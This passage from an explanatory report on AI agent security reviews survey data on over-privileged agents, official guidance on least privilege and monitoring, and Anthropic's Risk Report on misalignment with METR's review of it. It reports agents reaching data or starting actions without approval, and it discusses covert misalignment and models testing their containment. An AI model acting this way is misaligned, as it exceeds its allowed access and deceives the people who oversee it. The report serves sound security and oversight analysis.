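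These cases do not show how often deployed agents cause harm. Most come from security tests that encouraged attacks and ran without the usual safeguards, at organisations with the means to search their records. Other organisations may have had incidents that nobody noticed.

### How much access agents are given

Over-privilege is harder to measure in agents than in phone apps, because a general-purpose agent has no fixed code to compare with its permissions. The best measurements count permissions that are clearly broad, such as the loose command rules that many Claude Code users have and the long-lived keys that most Azure customers keep for AI services. These counts don't measure what agents did with that access.

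Surveys provide broader but less reliable evidence. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers and includes expert comment from Illumio, which sells software for containing break-ins. Of the respondents, 70% let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change a production environment with nobody checking its work.

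In the same survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems accessed their data, but only 49% could audit every action an agent took. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval, and similar shares had seen one reach data it should not have seen or start an action nobody had approved. Respondents reported these incidents from memory, and those in organisations that keep poor logs will have fewer to recall.

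Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter of respondents named a list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI were near the top. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio explains that people find it hard to define a new agent's permissions and do not want to disrupt its work, so they start it without strict limits and plan to add them once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes".

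### What official guidance recommends

Official advice largely repeats the classic principles. OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models includes *excessive agency*, which means giving an agent more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. OWASP recommends narrow tools, minimal permissions and human approval for high-impact actions. It also cites complete mediation, advising developers to enforce authorisation in the systems that receive an agent's requests rather than letting the model decide what is allowed. OWASP's later list for agents has separate entries for misused tools and abused identities.

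In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. A separate version for groups makes sense because limits that contain one agent may not contain 1,200 that can communicate with each other. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells designers to plan for a hijacked model, and AISI says containment should not depend on a model "choosing not to test its boundaries".

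The evidence for restricting permissions outside the model is fairly good. Researchers have compared agents with and without such restrictions in the same tests, and permissions also reduced the damage from flawed Chrome extensions. The evidence for closing off the network is weaker, because it comes mainly from incidents in which the network was open. Those incidents show clearly how the harm occurred, but not how often a destination list would fail against an agent trying to get around it.

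Human approval has the weakest support of the common recommendations. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and the AISI case is a single success by an unusually well-placed reviewer. Monitoring has moderate support. It ended both the AISI and OpenAI incidents, but only after the agents had acted against outsiders. All of this evidence concerns individual measures, so it does not establish whether organisations that follow the guidance as a whole suffer fewer losses than those that don't.

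OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own incident. It still considers least privilege, isolation and strong authentication vital, but warns against assuming that any one control is fully robust. It also plans to have its own models attack its research systems regularly, because a boundary that worked last month may have a gap after an unrelated change.

### Safeguards or limited capability

Agents have caused little serious harm so far, even though they have broad access and their boundaries often have gaps. Safeguards may be working, the models may rarely have harmful aims, or they may not yet be able to do much harm unnoticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on all three explanations in its argument about catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

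| Basis of the argument | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| Limited capability | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| The models' aims | Unknown misalignment that is severe and affects everything a model does is very unlikely |
| Safeguards against known misalignment, or unknown misalignment limited to certain contexts | Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated |
| Safeguards against unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does | Catastrophic harm is somewhat likely to be mitigated |

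The bounding argument assumes the last case, in which a component is already working against its owner and nobody has recognised it as hostile. Anthropic expresses the least confidence in its safeguards for this case. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's report also covers an instance in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them.

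METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

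Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the written case and did not test the safeguards. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

An earlier review by METR (2026) reached a similar result about a different danger, that Claude Opus 4.6 might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded from other evidence that the model could not do this work.

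Limited capability makes agents safer, but nobody set that limit, and it weakens with each new model. Developers therefore have to reassess the same settings, ideally by live attack, whenever they change the model. AISI, for example, had judged the risk of its open network connection acceptable for earlier models, and by its own account did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced.
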